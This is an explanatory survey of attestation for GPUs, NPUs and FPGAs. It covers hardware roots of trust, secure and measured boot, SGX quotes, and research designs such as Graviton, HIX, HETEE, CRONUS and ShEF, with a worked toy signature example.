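# Attestation for AI accelerators: hardware roots of trust, secure boot, and remote, local and task-level attestation

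## What attestation is meant to prove, and the parts it is made of

Attestation is a procedure in which a computing device gives another party cryptographic evidence of what the device is and what software it started. It matters most for trusted execution environments (TEEs), the parts of a chip or machine that hardware isolates from all other software, including the owner's. Processors in PCs and servers have offered attestation for many years, but it is recent for accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) and neural processing units (NPUs) that do heavy computation under a CPU's control. *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first formal study of accelerator TEEs to 2018, and 41 of the 51 designs in its survey appeared in 2022 or later.

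The typical user is a hospital that wants to run a model on patient records, or a company that serves a model whose weights it keeps secret, on a GPU in someone else's data centre. The data centre's owner controls the host, meaning the computer that holds the GPU, along with its operating system and hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several virtual machines). Everything the user learns about the GPU passes through that software. According to Wang and colleagues, a hostile host could read data waiting in its memory, swap the input or the code, reorder or drop pieces of work, and write to the GPU's control registers. It could also send the work to an emulated device, a program that imitates a GPU and reads whatever arrives.

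A TEE on the accelerator blocks many of these attacks, but only if the accelerator really has one and has it switched on, and a user at a distance can see neither. So there are five things the user wants to know:

- Is the chip genuine, or a program posing as one?
- Which firmware did it start? Firmware, in the definition of the US standards agency NIST, is software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware.
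- How is it configured? A debug mode, for example, may let an operator read another customer's data in the clear.
- Which job will it run? A genuine, well-configured chip will still compute the wrong thing if the host hands it altered code. Per-task attestation, a check of every task in a queue before the queue runs, deals with this question.
- Does all of this still hold an hour later?

In practice, people use attestation to decide whether to release a key. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes a manufacturer that ships devices with an encrypted machine-learning model on them. The manufacturer's server sends the decryption key only after a protected part of the device has attested to the server.

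### Hashes, keys and the hardware root of trust

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256), and nobody can in practice find two inputs that give the same value. The hash of a piece of code or a set of settings therefore works as a fingerprint, which engineers call a measurement. The holder of a private key can put a digital signature on data, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or company. A message authentication code (MAC) protects data with one secret key that both sides share. It takes less computation than a signature, but anyone who can check a MAC can also produce one, so it can't prove to a third party who produced it.

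Attestation needs a key that the owner of the machine cannot read. The manufacturer builds this key into the chip, along with start-up code that cannot be changed. Together they form the hardware root of trust, on which all later proofs depend. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual forms: a trusted platform module (TPM), which is a tamper-resistant security component; a secret in fuses on the processor itself; and a physical unclonable function, which derives a secret from small manufacturing differences between chips.

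A root of trust is much harder for an attacker with physical access to defeat when it is on the same piece of silicon as the processor it protects than when it is on a separate chip. *Caliptra*, the CHIPS Alliance's specification of an open root of trust for data-centre CPUs, GPUs and other chips, warns that a reasonably skilled physical attacker can bypass a separate security chip by inserting a device into the wiring.

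The root of trust has no layer below it that could measure it. Birkholz and colleagues define roots of trust roughly this way, as the components for which there is no evidence and for which somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch. The user therefore has to trust the manufacturing process too. If the manufacturer generates the keys outside the chip and copies them in, anyone who steals a copy on the way can forge reports. If the chip generates its own key, the private key never leaves the chip, but the manufacturer must make sure that it certifies the chip's public key and not one substituted by an attacker.

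### Secure boot and measured boot

When a chip powers on, it runs a small program stored in read-only memory. This program loads the next stage, such as a bootloader, which then loads the main firmware. Secure boot and measured boot differ in what each stage does just before it hands over control.

In secure boot, each stage checks the manufacturer's signature on the next stage and runs it only if the signature is valid. In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one and records it in a place that later stages cannot rewrite. A TPM keeps such records in special registers. As the network-equipment maker Juniper explains, software cannot write these registers directly, and only a hardware reset clears them. Software can only "extend" a register, which means hashing a new measurement into whatever the register already holds:

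new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every stage and on their order. A malicious bootloader cannot erase its own trace, because the previous stage made that entry before the bootloader ran.

Secure boot keeps unsigned code off the chip, but a remote user cannot tell whether the check took place or which signed version passed it. For example, if version 2.0 has a publicly known vulnerability, its signature is still as valid as that of version 2.1. A chip can store a minimum version number in fuses and refuse anything older, but the user cannot see that number either. With measured boot, the chip records which version started, and the user can learn this once the chip signs the record and sends it out.

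Measured boot alone, however, does not stop a compromised system from starting. The UEFI Forum (2019), which maintains the start-up standard for PCs, says this of US guidelines that ask firmware only to detect and report changes. Designers therefore combine measured boot with secure boot. *SoK: Hardware-supported Trusted Execution Environments* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022) found that TEEs in practice both measure each component and check its integrity before running it. Accelerators with a root of trust can do the same, including Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU that checks its own firmware as it starts.

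### The report, and who checks it

An attestation report is a signed statement by the device that lists its measurements and settings. It normally also contains a nonce, a fresh random number just sent by the party checking the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. Many designs leave room for extra data supplied by the device. A protected program can put the hash of a newly made public key there, so that the signature covers the key too. Without this link between report and connection, the host, which carries all the messages, could forward a valid report and then give the user its own encryption key.

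RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) architecture for remote attestation procedures (RATS), defines the parties to this exchange (Birkholz et al.). It is informational and prescribes no message format. The attester is the device that produces evidence. The verifier checks the evidence against a policy and issues a result, and the relying party acts on that result, for example by releasing a key. The verifier relies on an endorser, who vouches for the device's signing key, and a reference value provider, who publishes the measurements that good firmware should have. For a GPU, the manufacturer commonly fills both roles and may also run the verifier, as Nvidia does with its remote attestation service.

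RFC 9334 separates the verifier from the relying party because evidence is complicated and differs between vendors, and a relying party such as a bank or hospital should not need code that understands every chip's format. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and gets the result back. In both models the relying party trusts the verifier, so it is exposed to the verifier's carelessness.

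### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers small enough to check by hand. Its steps follow *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*, a 2019 paper on the HETEE design. In that design, the chip's fuses hold a private signing key, and the data owner starts the exchange by sending a random nonce.

The manufacturer burns the private key 7 into a chip's fuses at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key, 3. Both keys work modulo 33, as in the RSA signature scheme. The chip signs a number x by computing x⁷ mod 33. Anyone can check a signature s by computing s³ mod 33 and seeing whether the result is x. The manufacturer also publishes a reference value of 12, which is the measurement of its current firmware, version 2.1.

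1. The verifier picks the nonce 5 and sends it to the chip by way of the host.
2. The chip recorded the measurement 12 when it started. Its debug mode is off, which it writes as 0. The report is therefore (12, 0, 5).
3. The chip condenses the report into one number. A real chip would apply a function such as SHA-256. Here the rule is measurement plus debug setting plus three times the nonce, modulo 33, which gives 12 + 0 + 15 = 27. The signature is 27⁷ mod 33 = 3.
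4. The verifier receives the report, the signature 3 and the certificate. It confirms that the manufacturer signed the certificate. It computes 3³ = 27, applies the condensing rule to the report, and gets 27 as well, so the signature is good. The nonce is the one it sent, the debug mode is off, and the measurement equals the reference value. The relying party releases its key.

Suppose the machine's owner saves this report, then replaces the chip with an emulator. A new user arrives and the verifier sends the nonce 8. If the host replays the old report, the verifier finds a 5 where it expects an 8 and rejects it. A verifier that sent no nonce, or did not check it, would accept the replay. If the host changes the 5 to an 8, the condensed value becomes 12 + 0 + 24 = 36, which is 3 modulo 33, while the old signature still yields 27. The emulator cannot sign the new value without the fused key,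 and a key of its own would have no certificate from the manufacturer. This small example is not itself secure. Anyone can work out the private key from 3 and 33, and a plain sum lets an attacker offset a change in the nonce with a change in the measurement. Full-length keys and a proper hash function prevent both attacks.

Outdated firmware is harder to catch. The owner puts the real chip back and loads version 2.0, which has the measurement 18 and a security hole the owner means to exploit. The manufacturer signed version 2.0 when it was new, so secure boot lets it run. The verifier again sends the nonce 8. The condensed value is 18 + 0 + 24 = 42, or 9 modulo 33, and the chip signs it as 9⁷ mod 33 = 15. The signature check gives 15³ mod 33 = 9, which matches. The certificate is genuine and the nonce is right. Only comparing 18 with the reference value 12 reveals the old version. A verifier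 that stops after checking the signature will miss it, and so will one whose list of acceptable values still includes 18. Catching old firmware therefore depends on somebody keeping that list up to date. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still listed the common format for such lists as a draft in 2026.

If version 2.1 has a flaw that nobody has published, an attacker may use it to take over the firmware while it runs, and no list will catch this. The recorded measurement stays at 12 because it describes the code as the chip loaded it, so the chip still produces a flawless report when given a new nonce.

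A nonce dates the signature and says little about the age of what the chip signed. Birkholz and colleagues put this into a formula. For a measurement to count as recent, the verifier needs

(time of check − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold

If a GPU started forty days ago and answers a verifier's request within two seconds, the answer is at most about two seconds old, but the measurements in it may be forty days old. The verifier can time the answer on its own clock, but it relies on the device to report how long ago it started. Even a recent measurement leaves a gap, since the device's state can change immediately after it signs. Asking again every minute does not help much when the chip takes its measurements only at start-up.

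### Local and remote attestation in Intel SGX

The exchange in the example is remote attestation, which is proof to a party on another machine, normally with a signature that chains to the manufacturer. Local attestation is proof between two protected environments on the same machine, normally with a shared secret key. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE for CPUs, builds remote attestation from local attestation.

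SGX protects a region of a program's memory, which Intel calls an enclave. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013), Intel's account of the mechanism, explains how an enclave gets its measurement. While untrusted software builds the enclave, the processor logs each memory page's contents, position and security flags. The SHA-256 hash of this log is the measurement, which serves as the enclave's identity.

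Suppose enclave A must prove to enclave B, on the same processor, that it is a real enclave running certain code. A first obtains B's measurement, over any channel, secure or not. It then calls the processor instruction EREPORT with B as the target. The processor writes a report containing A's measurement and attributes, plus 256 bits chosen by A, and adds a MAC under a key that only B and EREPORT can use. B fetches this key with a second instruction, EGETKEY, and recomputes the MAC. If the values match, the report came from the same processor, and B can then examine A's measurement. The two enclaves need no certificate and no contact with Intel.

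A remote customer cannot check this MAC, and giving customers the key would let them forge reports. SGX therefore includes a special program called the quoting enclave. The customer first sends a nonce. The application's enclave creates a fresh public key, hashes it together with its answer to the nonce, and puts the hash in the free field of a report addressed to the quoting enclave. The quoting enclave checks the MAC, as B did, and replaces it with a signature under a device-specific private key, producing what Intel calls a quote. The customer checks the signature and the hash, then encrypts its secrets to the enclave's public key so that the host, which relays every message, cannot read them.

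The signing key is tied to the processor's firmware version, which provides a second defence against outdated firmware. Anati and colleagues advise replacing the key whenever an update changes that firmware. The original scheme used group signatures, which a verifier can check without learning which processor signed. Ménétrey and colleagues describe a later alternative that uses ordinary elliptic-curve signatures and lets operators run their own verification infrastructure instead of calling Intel's service each time. In either scheme, remote attestation takes more computation than local attestation because the verifier has to perform public-key operations and often check a chain of certificates.

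### What a CPU's report leaves out

Anati and colleagues state that the trusted computing base (TCB) for an SGX quote, meaning everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold, consists of the processor's hardware and firmware and the software inside the enclave. This does not include a GPU, which has its own firmware and memory and connects to the CPU over the PCIe bus, the standard connection for expansion cards. The CPU does not measure the GPU's firmware when it starts an enclave. Schneider and colleagues note that TEE designs often treat peripherals as untrusted, partly because an attacker may be able to exploit their firmware remotely.

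The same holds for a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which the CPU isolates and encrypts against the host. Its report can show that the right operating system started and, if the measured software includes the GPU driver, that the right driver is there too. But the driver reaches the card over a bus that the host can interfere with, and it cannot tell a GPU from an emulated device that returns the expected values. A user who checks only the CPU's report could therefore send model weights from an intact CVM to an emulator. Systems that put the CPU and GPU on one chip are a partial exception. Wang and colleagues found Arm-based designs in which the CPU's root of trust also helps to check the accelerator.

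When an accelerator is a separate card, the evidence has to come from the card itself. RFC 9334 treats a machine with such a card as a composite device, in which every part is an attester and a lead attester collects the evidence and passes it on. This requires a GPU with a key and a measured boot, and a manufacturer that publishes reference values. Of the 44 accelerator devices Wang and colleagues counted in the designs they surveyed, 34 had no attestation. Only Huawei, Graphcore and Nvidia had implemented a complete mechanism on specific products.

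## 2018 to 2022: The first GPU designs, attested by the GPU itself or by its driver

In 2018 GPUs had no TEE of their own, and there were two ways to extend a CPU's protection to them. A manufacturer could build a key into the GPU, which meant changing the chip, or trusted hardware and software beside the GPU could attest it. Four research designs explored these options between 2018 and 2022: Graviton, HIX, HETEE and CRONUS. Their evaluations used real workloads and real GPUs, but the security hardware was emulated or only partly built, so the performance figures are estimates of the overhead such hardware would add.

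### Graviton: the GPU holds the key

A program uses a GPU through the driver, the part of the operating system that controls the device. The driver allocates GPU memory by writing page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations. It also submits the program's commands through queues called channels, which the GPU's command processor reads to start the work. A hostile driver can therefore map one customer's memory into another customer's program, or change which code a command starts.

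*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed that only the command processor, not the driver, should be able to write the page tables. A context is the memory, channels and registers that belong to one program. The driver still chooses where in memory an object goes, but the command processor rejects any request that would give a page of one protected context to another.

Volos and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all software on the host, including the hypervisor, and can tap the PCIe bus and the server's main memory. They trust the CPU and GPU packages and their firmware. They also treat the GPU's own memory as safe because recent server GPUs stack it next to the processor, on a silicon layer inside the package, where an attacker can hardly reach it. They exclude side channels, such as the timing of memory accesses, and denial-of-service attacks.

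The root of trust is an endorsement key that the manufacturer burns into the GPU's fuses and that never leaves the package. Each time the GPU starts, it generates a new pair of attestation keys, stores the private one in the command processor and signs the public one with the endorsement key. The driver sends the signed key to a certificate authority, which checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of endorsement keys and issues a certificate for the attestation key. The driver keeps this certificate and gives it to the user when they open a context. The user does not have to trust the driver, because it cannot forge a certificate.

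On the user's side, the GPU runtime takes part in the exchange. This is the library that turns a program's calls into GPU commands, and it runs either in a CPU enclave or on a machine at the user's own premises. It opens a protected context as follows:

1. The runtime creates a public and a private key and sends the public key with a new command, CH_CREATE.
2. The command processor generates a fresh channel encryption key. It stores this key, the user's public key and a counter in a region of GPU memory that neither the host nor any program on the GPU can reach.
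3. The command processor encrypts the channel key with the user's public key and places the result in a quote. The quote also holds a hash of the public key, the channel's identifier, the firmware version, and flags that show whether debugging and preemption (interrupting one program to run another) are on. The command processor signs the quote with the attestation key.
4. The driver passes the quote and the certificate to the runtime. The runtime checks the certificate and the signature, confirms that the hash matches its own public key, and decrypts the channel key.

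These checks establish who signed the quote and for whom. The user still has to compare the firmware version and flags with acceptable values. The quote contains a version number instead of the hash that a measured boot would provide, and the design trusts the firmware identified by that number.

The exchange has no separate nonce. A public key generated for this one context serves the same purpose, because the GPU cannot have signed the key's hash before the key existed. A host that replays an old quote or substitutes its own public key fails the last check. In tests, creating a protected context took 253 milliseconds, compared with 78 for an ordinary one. Generating the RSA key took three quarters of the 253 milliseconds.

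The quote covers the platform but not the user's code, which is not yet on the GPU. A second command, CH_MEASURE, measures the code by taking a range of addresses in the context and returning a digest of the pages' contents, with a MAC computed under the channel key. Because the measurement is authenticated only by a MAC, the runtime can verify it but cannot use it as proof to a third party. The command that maps memory also returns a MAC-protected summary, which the runtime uses to confirm that the new pages lie in the part of GPU memory that the host cannot read.

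The runtime needs CH_MEASURE as soon as it starts copying data. Graviton decrypts data with a program on the GPU, and the first copy of that program must cross the bus unencrypted. The runtime therefore places the program in protected memory, has the command processor measure it, and compares the digest with one it computed itself. If they match, the runtime can send secrets. It encrypts the data under a fresh key, tells the GPU to fetch the ciphertext, and launches the decryption program with the data's address, the key and the expected authentication tag. The program decrypts the data only if the tag is correct.

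The runtime sends a kernel (a GPU program) the same way. It copies the kernel's code and constants in encrypted form, then sends an encrypted launch command. The runtime encrypts commands under the channel key with AES-GCM, an authenticated encryption mode, and uses the counter so that the command processor can detect any command the host drops, repeats or reorders. Because the user obtained the channel key through a valid quote, the one attestation at the start protects every later launch in that context. This is single-task attestation; per-task attestation came with an NPU design in 2024.

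Volos and colleagues could not reprogram the command processor of a commercial GPU, so they emulated their new commands on two Nvidia cards, a GTX 780 and a Titan Black, with an open-source driver and runtime. A software layer translated each new command into existing ones that raised an interrupt, and a handler on the host then carried out the command by writing to GPU memory over the bus. In the prototype, the trusted unit's work therefore ran on the host, which the design does not trust. This setup is enough to measure speed, but it doesn't test the security of the attestation. The team also left the runtime outside an SGX enclave.

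The reported overhead was 17% for training an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs, 26% for an option-pricing program, and 33% for training a network on the MNIST handwritten digits. The 17% assumes a hardware decryption engine that no GPU in the test had. Its effect was estimated by sending commands unencrypted and adding a delay taken from published figures for such an engine. With decryption in software, CIFAR-10 training ran 53% slower than normal, because that network launches many short kernels and decrypting each launch command took 3 microseconds in software against an estimated 30 nanoseconds in hardware. Interrupt handling, on the other hand, made memory allocation slower in the test than it would be on a real Graviton chip.

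### HIX: an enclave vouches for a GPU with no key

Graviton needs a GPU maker that is willing to change its chips. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (HIX; Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) leaves the GPU unchanged and modifies the CPU and the PCIe hardware instead. The GPU has no key, so it can't sign anything, and HIX identifies it by its place on the bus. If the CPU can show that a real GPU occupies that place and that no software can divert messages on the way there, then the device that answers must be that GPU.

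HIX moves the critical part of the driver out of the operating system and into an SGX enclave, the GPU enclave. Ordinary SGX protects only an enclave's own memory, but software controls a PCIe device through memory-mapped I/O, reading and writing special addresses that the hardware routes to the device. HIX therefore adds two processor instructions. The enclave uses EGCREATE to claim a GPU by its position on the bus. The processor checks that the device is physical hardware and that no other enclave owns it, then records the claim in protected memory. The enclave uses EGADD to register the addresses through which it will control the GPU. From then on, the processor's address-translation unit denies all other software, including the operating system, access to those addresses.

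The operating system could still redirect messages further along. The PCIe root complex, which connects the CPU to the bus, uses registers to determine which device receives which address, and privileged software can normally rewrite these registers. EGCREATE therefore locks them, after which the root complex discards any request to change the address map or the route to the GPU. HIX also adds the locked values to the enclave's measurement, so a party that attests the enclave also gets evidence of the route.

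Next the enclave reads the GPU's BIOS, the start-up code stored on the card, and measures it to check that it is genuine. It then resets the GPU to remove any program that an earlier user left behind.

A user's application runs in an enclave of its own, and the two enclaves have to establish trust in each other before any data moves:

1. The user enclave and the GPU enclave attest to each other locally, through the SGX reports described above, so that each knows which code the other contains.
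2. The two enclaves and the GPU run a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In its three-party form, each party picks a secret number (a, b and c), and they pass around partial results until each can compute the same value, g^(abc) mod p. An eavesdropper who sees the partial results cannot derive it.
3. The user enclave encrypts its data with the resulting key and places it in ordinary shared memory. It then sends a request to the GPU enclave, which tells the GPU to copy the ciphertext and launches a decryption program there.

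Because all three hold the same key, the GPU enclave never needs to decrypt and re-encrypt the data. A counter in the messages prevents replay. A remote user can also attest the GPU enclave to confirm that a genuine Intel processor is running the driver code that the GPU's vendor supplied.

Authentication in step 2 is weakest for the GPU. Local attestation authenticates the two enclaves to each other, but only the locked route authenticates the GPU. Jang and colleagues list, among the attacks to prevent, one in which the operating system diverts the exchange and the enclave agrees a key with some other device.

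The lockdown stops software from doing this, but not a person with physical access to the machine. Someone could insert a device between the CPU and the card, on the locked route, without changing any register. Jang and colleagues state that special hardware could inject PCIe packets, and that a secure route would then not protect control of the GPU. The GPU enclave relies on access control for its commands and does not encrypt them, so the GPU cannot distinguish a forged command from a real one. An inserted device could also answer the key exchange in the GPU's place, and the enclave would have no signature to check. Graviton resists the same device because its quote is signed and its command processor accepts only commands under the channel key. The HIX paper excludes physical attacks on the bus and on GPU memory, and describes this as a trade-off for using unmodified GPUs.

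HIX handles the case in which the host kills the GPU enclave in the middle of a job. The processor keeps its record that the enclave owns the GPU, so no other software can reach the GPU or its data, and a new GPU enclave can't claim it. The GPU becomes available again only after a cold restart of the machine, which also clears the GPU's memory.

The prototype ran in a virtual machine on an Intel desktop processor. The hypervisor emulated the new instructions, an emulated PCIe port blocked changes to the routing registers, and the computation ran on a real Nvidia GTX 580. On nine programs from Rodinia, a standard set of GPU benchmarks, HIX was 26.8% slower on average than the same software without protection (the paper's summary gives 26%). A path-finding program that moves 256 megabytes to the GPU and computes little took two and a half times as long, while a Gaussian elimination program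 that computes for a long time on little data showed no slowdown. Three short programs ran faster because HIX sets up a GPU task more quickly than the baseline software.

### HETEE: one controller for a rack of ordinary accelerators

HIX still needs a new CPU and a new root complex, but HETEE, the design in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*, needs no change to any existing chip. It adds a small separate computer, the security controller, with its own processor, memory and operating system. The controller, the accelerators and a set of PCIe switches share a tamper-resistant box, and the servers connect to the box from outside. The controller can reconfigure the switches to assign an accelerator to a server for ordinary work or take it back for protected work. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2020) presented the design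 for whole racks a year later in *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*.

The controller attests itself to the user on behalf of everything in the box, using the same exchange as the worked example above. The proposed signature scheme is anonymous, like the group signatures that Intel first used for SGX. A key exchange tied to the attestation gives the two sides a shared secret. The user then sends encrypted code and data through a queue in memory, and the controller decrypts them, runs the GPU driver and Nvidia's CUDA software itself, and returns encrypted results.

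The signed measurement covers only the controller's firmware and system software. The design leaves out the accelerators on the grounds that the controller clears them whenever it switches tasks, so they hold no earlier state worth measuring. The user's own program doesn't need to be measured either, because the user sends it over the encrypted channel.

The argument depends on how thorough the clearing is. The authors tested several methods on an Nvidia Titan X:

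- Cutting the power clears everything but takes minutes.
- Nvidia's own reset tool took 975 milliseconds. It cleared the main types of memory, and the authors could not determine what happened to the rest.
- Calls in the CUDA library took 53 to 71 milliseconds but freed only the resources of the current program.
- Hand-written programs that overwrite each kind of memory took about 94 milliseconds in total, nearly all of it for the two largest.

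The final design combines custom programs with the library calls, which clears most of the known state. According to the paper, software cannot reach some hidden buffers in a GPU, and a complete clean-up needs the vendor's help.

Clearing the memory also leaves the accelerator's firmware in place. HETEE assumes that this firmware is sound and always resets correctly, even though an untrusted server may have just been controlling the accelerator. If that server had installed altered firmware that survives a reset, the controller's report would be the same.

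HETEE was meant to keep the trusted computing base small, but its controller runs a version of Linux along with TensorFlow, CUDA and the drivers. The paper leaves trimming Linux to future work.

For the prototype, the team built the controller on a board with an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can reprogram) and connected it to four Nvidia Tesla M40 GPUs. No suitable version of CUDA existed for the board's Arm processor, so the board decrypted each task and sent it back to the host, which ran the GPU driver. The data therefore passed unencrypted through the machine that the design treats as hostile. The team used this arrangement to measure speed, and argued that the extra trip made its results conservative. Across six image-recognition networks, throughput fell by an average of 12.34% when classifying images and 9.87% when training. The time to classify a single batch more than doubled.

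### CRONUS: trust between enclaves on different devices

In HIX and HETEE, one trusted component controls the accelerators. A job that uses a CPU, a GPU and an NPU would then have to trust all their drivers, and a fault in one could bring down the others. *CRONUS* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) splits this component up using Arm TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal world for the ordinary operating system and a secure world that the normal world cannot access. Newer versions of TrustZone also allow several isolated partitions within the secure world. CRONUS gives each device its own partition, with a small operating system that contains only that device's driver. A job then consists of several small enclaves, one for each kind of computation, which call functions in one another.

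TrustZone has no remote attestation of its own (Wang and Oswald, 2024, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*), so CRONUS adds it. The secure monitor, the most privileged software on the processor, signs a report with a key that chains to a secret in the platform. The report contains hashes of the enclaves and of the small operating systems, the public keys of the accelerators, and the device tree, which lists the machine's hardware and the addresses and interrupts that each device uses. The untrusted operating system supplies the tree, so CRONUS rejects a tree in which devices overlap and does not let an accepted tree change until the next restart.

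Each accelerator has a vendor key, as in Graviton, and uses it to sign its configuration. The accelerator's small operating system checks that signature, and the remote user checks that the vendor endorses the public key in the report. The user therefore relies on software in the secure world to verify that the accelerator holds the matching private key.

A GPU enclave often does not exist yet when the user asks for the report. The user's check therefore includes a manifest, a file that lists for each enclave the type of device, the memory it needs, the functions that others may call and the hash of each piece of code. Later, when the CPU enclave creates the GPU enclave, local attestation confirms that the new enclave matches what the user approved, and the user does not have to attest again. The enclaves proceed as follows:

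1. On creation, the CPU enclave and the GPU enclave agree a secret by Diffie-Hellman exchange. CRONUS lets only the creator call the new enclave's functions.
2. The CPU enclave sends an attestation request through ordinary, untrusted memory and authenticates it with the secret.
3. The GPU enclave obtains a measurement report from the secure monitor, which signs it with a key reserved for local use. The GPU enclave authenticates the report with the shared secret and sends it back.
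4. The CPU enclave checks that the report comes from the same machine and describes the expected enclave.
5. The two set up a region of shared memory inside the secure world, and the GPU enclave proves over this region that it knows the secret.

The last step guards against an attacker who controls the normal world and can make a partition fail, then restart it with other code. This could happen after step 4 but before the shared memory is ready. The replacement might have the same identifier, but it would not have the secret.

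CRONUS also handles a partition that fails during the job. The software that manages the partitions first cuts every link to the failed partition's shared memory, so the CPU enclave's next access causes an error and sends no data to the replacement. The software then clears the device and the shared memory before loading a new operating system. Attestation in CRONUS therefore gives one assurance that lasts beyond the initial check, which is that the CPU enclave will detect a restart of the attested GPU partition before sending more data.

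After attestation, the enclaves exchange commands through the shared secure memory without encryption, which reduces overhead. On the same platform, CRONUS added less than 0.8% to neural network training time, compared with about 5.3% for Jiang and colleagues' own version of HIX. CRONUS's overhead stayed below 7.1% across all workloads. However, the commands are exposed to anyone who taps the memory bus, because TrustZone does not protect against that. Jiang and colleagues place physical attacks out of scope and suggest adding Arm's memory encryption and Nvidia's protected data transfer.

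No commercial chip supported partitions in the secure world when the team wrote. They tested the full design on Arm's software model of a processor, with a waiting loop in place of the GPU, and measured speed on a second emulator connected to real Nvidia GTX 2080 cards. The second emulator lacked the partition feature, so they isolated the small operating systems by other means. The NPU was simulated throughout, and an emulated device held the platform's secret key.

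### When the GPU signs and when an enclave vouches for it

| Design | Who signs for the remote user | What the signature covers | What ties the accelerator to it | Hostile device on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | The GPU | Firmware version, debug and preemption flags, the user's public key | A key in the GPU's fuses | Protected against |
| HIX | The CPU, through SGX | The driver enclave's code and the PCIe address map | The locked route | Out of scope |
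| HETEE | The security controller | The controller's firmware and system software | The tamper-resistant box | Depends on the box |
| CRONUS | Arm's secure monitor | Enclaves, small operating systems, device tree, accelerator's public key | The accelerator's key, which its small operating system checks | Out of scope |

Graviton's GPU signs its own attestation, so a user can check it from anywhere. The user can keep the runtime on their own premises and trust nothing in the data centre except the GPU package. HIX does not allow this, because its evidence that the GPU is genuine depends on routing registers that only the CPU in that machine can inspect. A remote user receives Intel's assurance that certain driver code is running, and has to infer from that code that the driver is communicating with a genuine GPU.

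An attacker who extracts an SGX signing key can forge the evidence for a HIX machine, using an emulator instead of a GPU, but cannot use that key to produce a Graviton quote. The stolen key would still harm a Graviton user whose runtime runs in an SGX enclave on the host, because a fake enclave could request a context from a genuine GPU and receive the channel key. Wang and Oswald's description of Graviton as avoiding the need for a TEE on the CPU side holds only for users who run the application on their own machine. Volos and colleagues themselves assume a CPU TEE for applications in the cloud and list its removal as future work.

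An enclave can, however, give the user evidence about software that runs outside the GPU. In HIX, the user learns which driver has sole control of the GPU. Graviton's quote does not cover the driver, so the design must make the driver harmless by moving its powers into the GPU's command processor. HIX users must trust the driver's code, whereas Graviton users must trust more complicated GPU firmware and hardware.

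The two approaches also differed in cost and delay, since Graviton needed a GPU maker's cooperation and HIX needed a CPU maker's. Wang and Oswald note that designs requiring hardware changes take a long time to reach production. Nvidia's H100, the first commercial GPU with confidential computing, later combined both approaches. The GPU produces its own attestation evidence, and the driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

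## 2021 to 2023: Attestation with no trusted CPU, and on a GPU with no key

The designs described so far need trusted hardware or software besides the accelerator throughout a job. In Graviton this can be the user's own computer, but it must then issue every command remotely. ShEF, for FPGAs, and the IPU Trusted Extensions, for a Graphcore machine-learning chip, tried to do without a trusted CPU. Another project, SAGE, kept an enclave on the CPU but did not need a key in the accelerator, so it could attest a GPU already on sale.

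### ShEF: an FPGA proves which circuit it will load

An FPGA takes its circuit from a file called a bitstream, so attesting an FPGA means proving which bitstream it has loaded. In the cloud, the customer's circuit shares the chip with one of the provider's. Amazon, which rents out FPGAs in its F1 servers, calls its circuit the Shell. The Shell is always loaded, and all of the customer's traffic to memory and the host passes through it.

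*ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) assumes that the attacker controls the host's software, the Shell and every wire outside the chip package. It also treats the FPGA's memory as untrusted, even when it is inside the package, because the Shell can intercept traffic to it. It trusts the FPGA's manufacturer and the developer of the customer's circuit, and uses no CPU TEE.

Commercial FPGAs already had secure boot, but it was meant for owners who handled the chip before deploying it. A defence company, for example, would load an AES key and the hash of a public key into the chip in a secure building before sending the device into the field. The chip could then decrypt the company's bitstreams and refuse any that the company had not signed. It had no private key to sign with, so it could not give evidence to a cloud customer who had never handled it.

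ShEF supplies the private signing key without changing the hardware. The manufacturer burns an AES key into each chip and generates a device key pair. It places the private key in the firmware of the chip's security processor, encrypts that firmware with the AES key, and publishes the public key through a certificate authority. The private key is therefore only as safe as the AES key. Both keys also exist outside the chip at the factory, where they could be stolen.

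To start a job, the driver resets the FPGA, which then boots as follows:

1. Code in read-only memory decrypts the security processor's firmware with the AES key.
2. The firmware loads a small program, the Security Kernel, onto a separate processor that runs only from its own on-chip memory. It hashes the Security Kernel and signs the hash with the device key.
3. The firmware uses this signature as the seed for a new pair of attestation keys. It then certifies the public one together with the Security Kernel's hash.
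4. The Security Kernel receives the attestation keys and the certificate, but never the device key.

An attacker who substitutes another Security Kernel gets a different attestation key and a certificate that contains the wrong hash.

The circuit's developer, not the customer, checks the evidence. The developer has encrypted the bitstream and runs a server that holds the key. When a customer contacts this server, the server sends a nonce and a fresh public key to the Security Kernel, which hashes the encrypted bitstream and returns a signed report. The report contains the nonce, the bitstream's hash, the Security Kernel's hash and the certificate from step 3. The server and the Security Kernel also agree on a session key, which the Security Kernel signs so that the host cannot insert itself between them. The server checks the signatures back to the manufacturer, compares the Security Kernel's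 hash with a public list, and checks the nonce and the bitstream's hash. If everything matches, it sends the bitstream key. The Security Kernel then decrypts the bitstream in on-chip memory and loads it.

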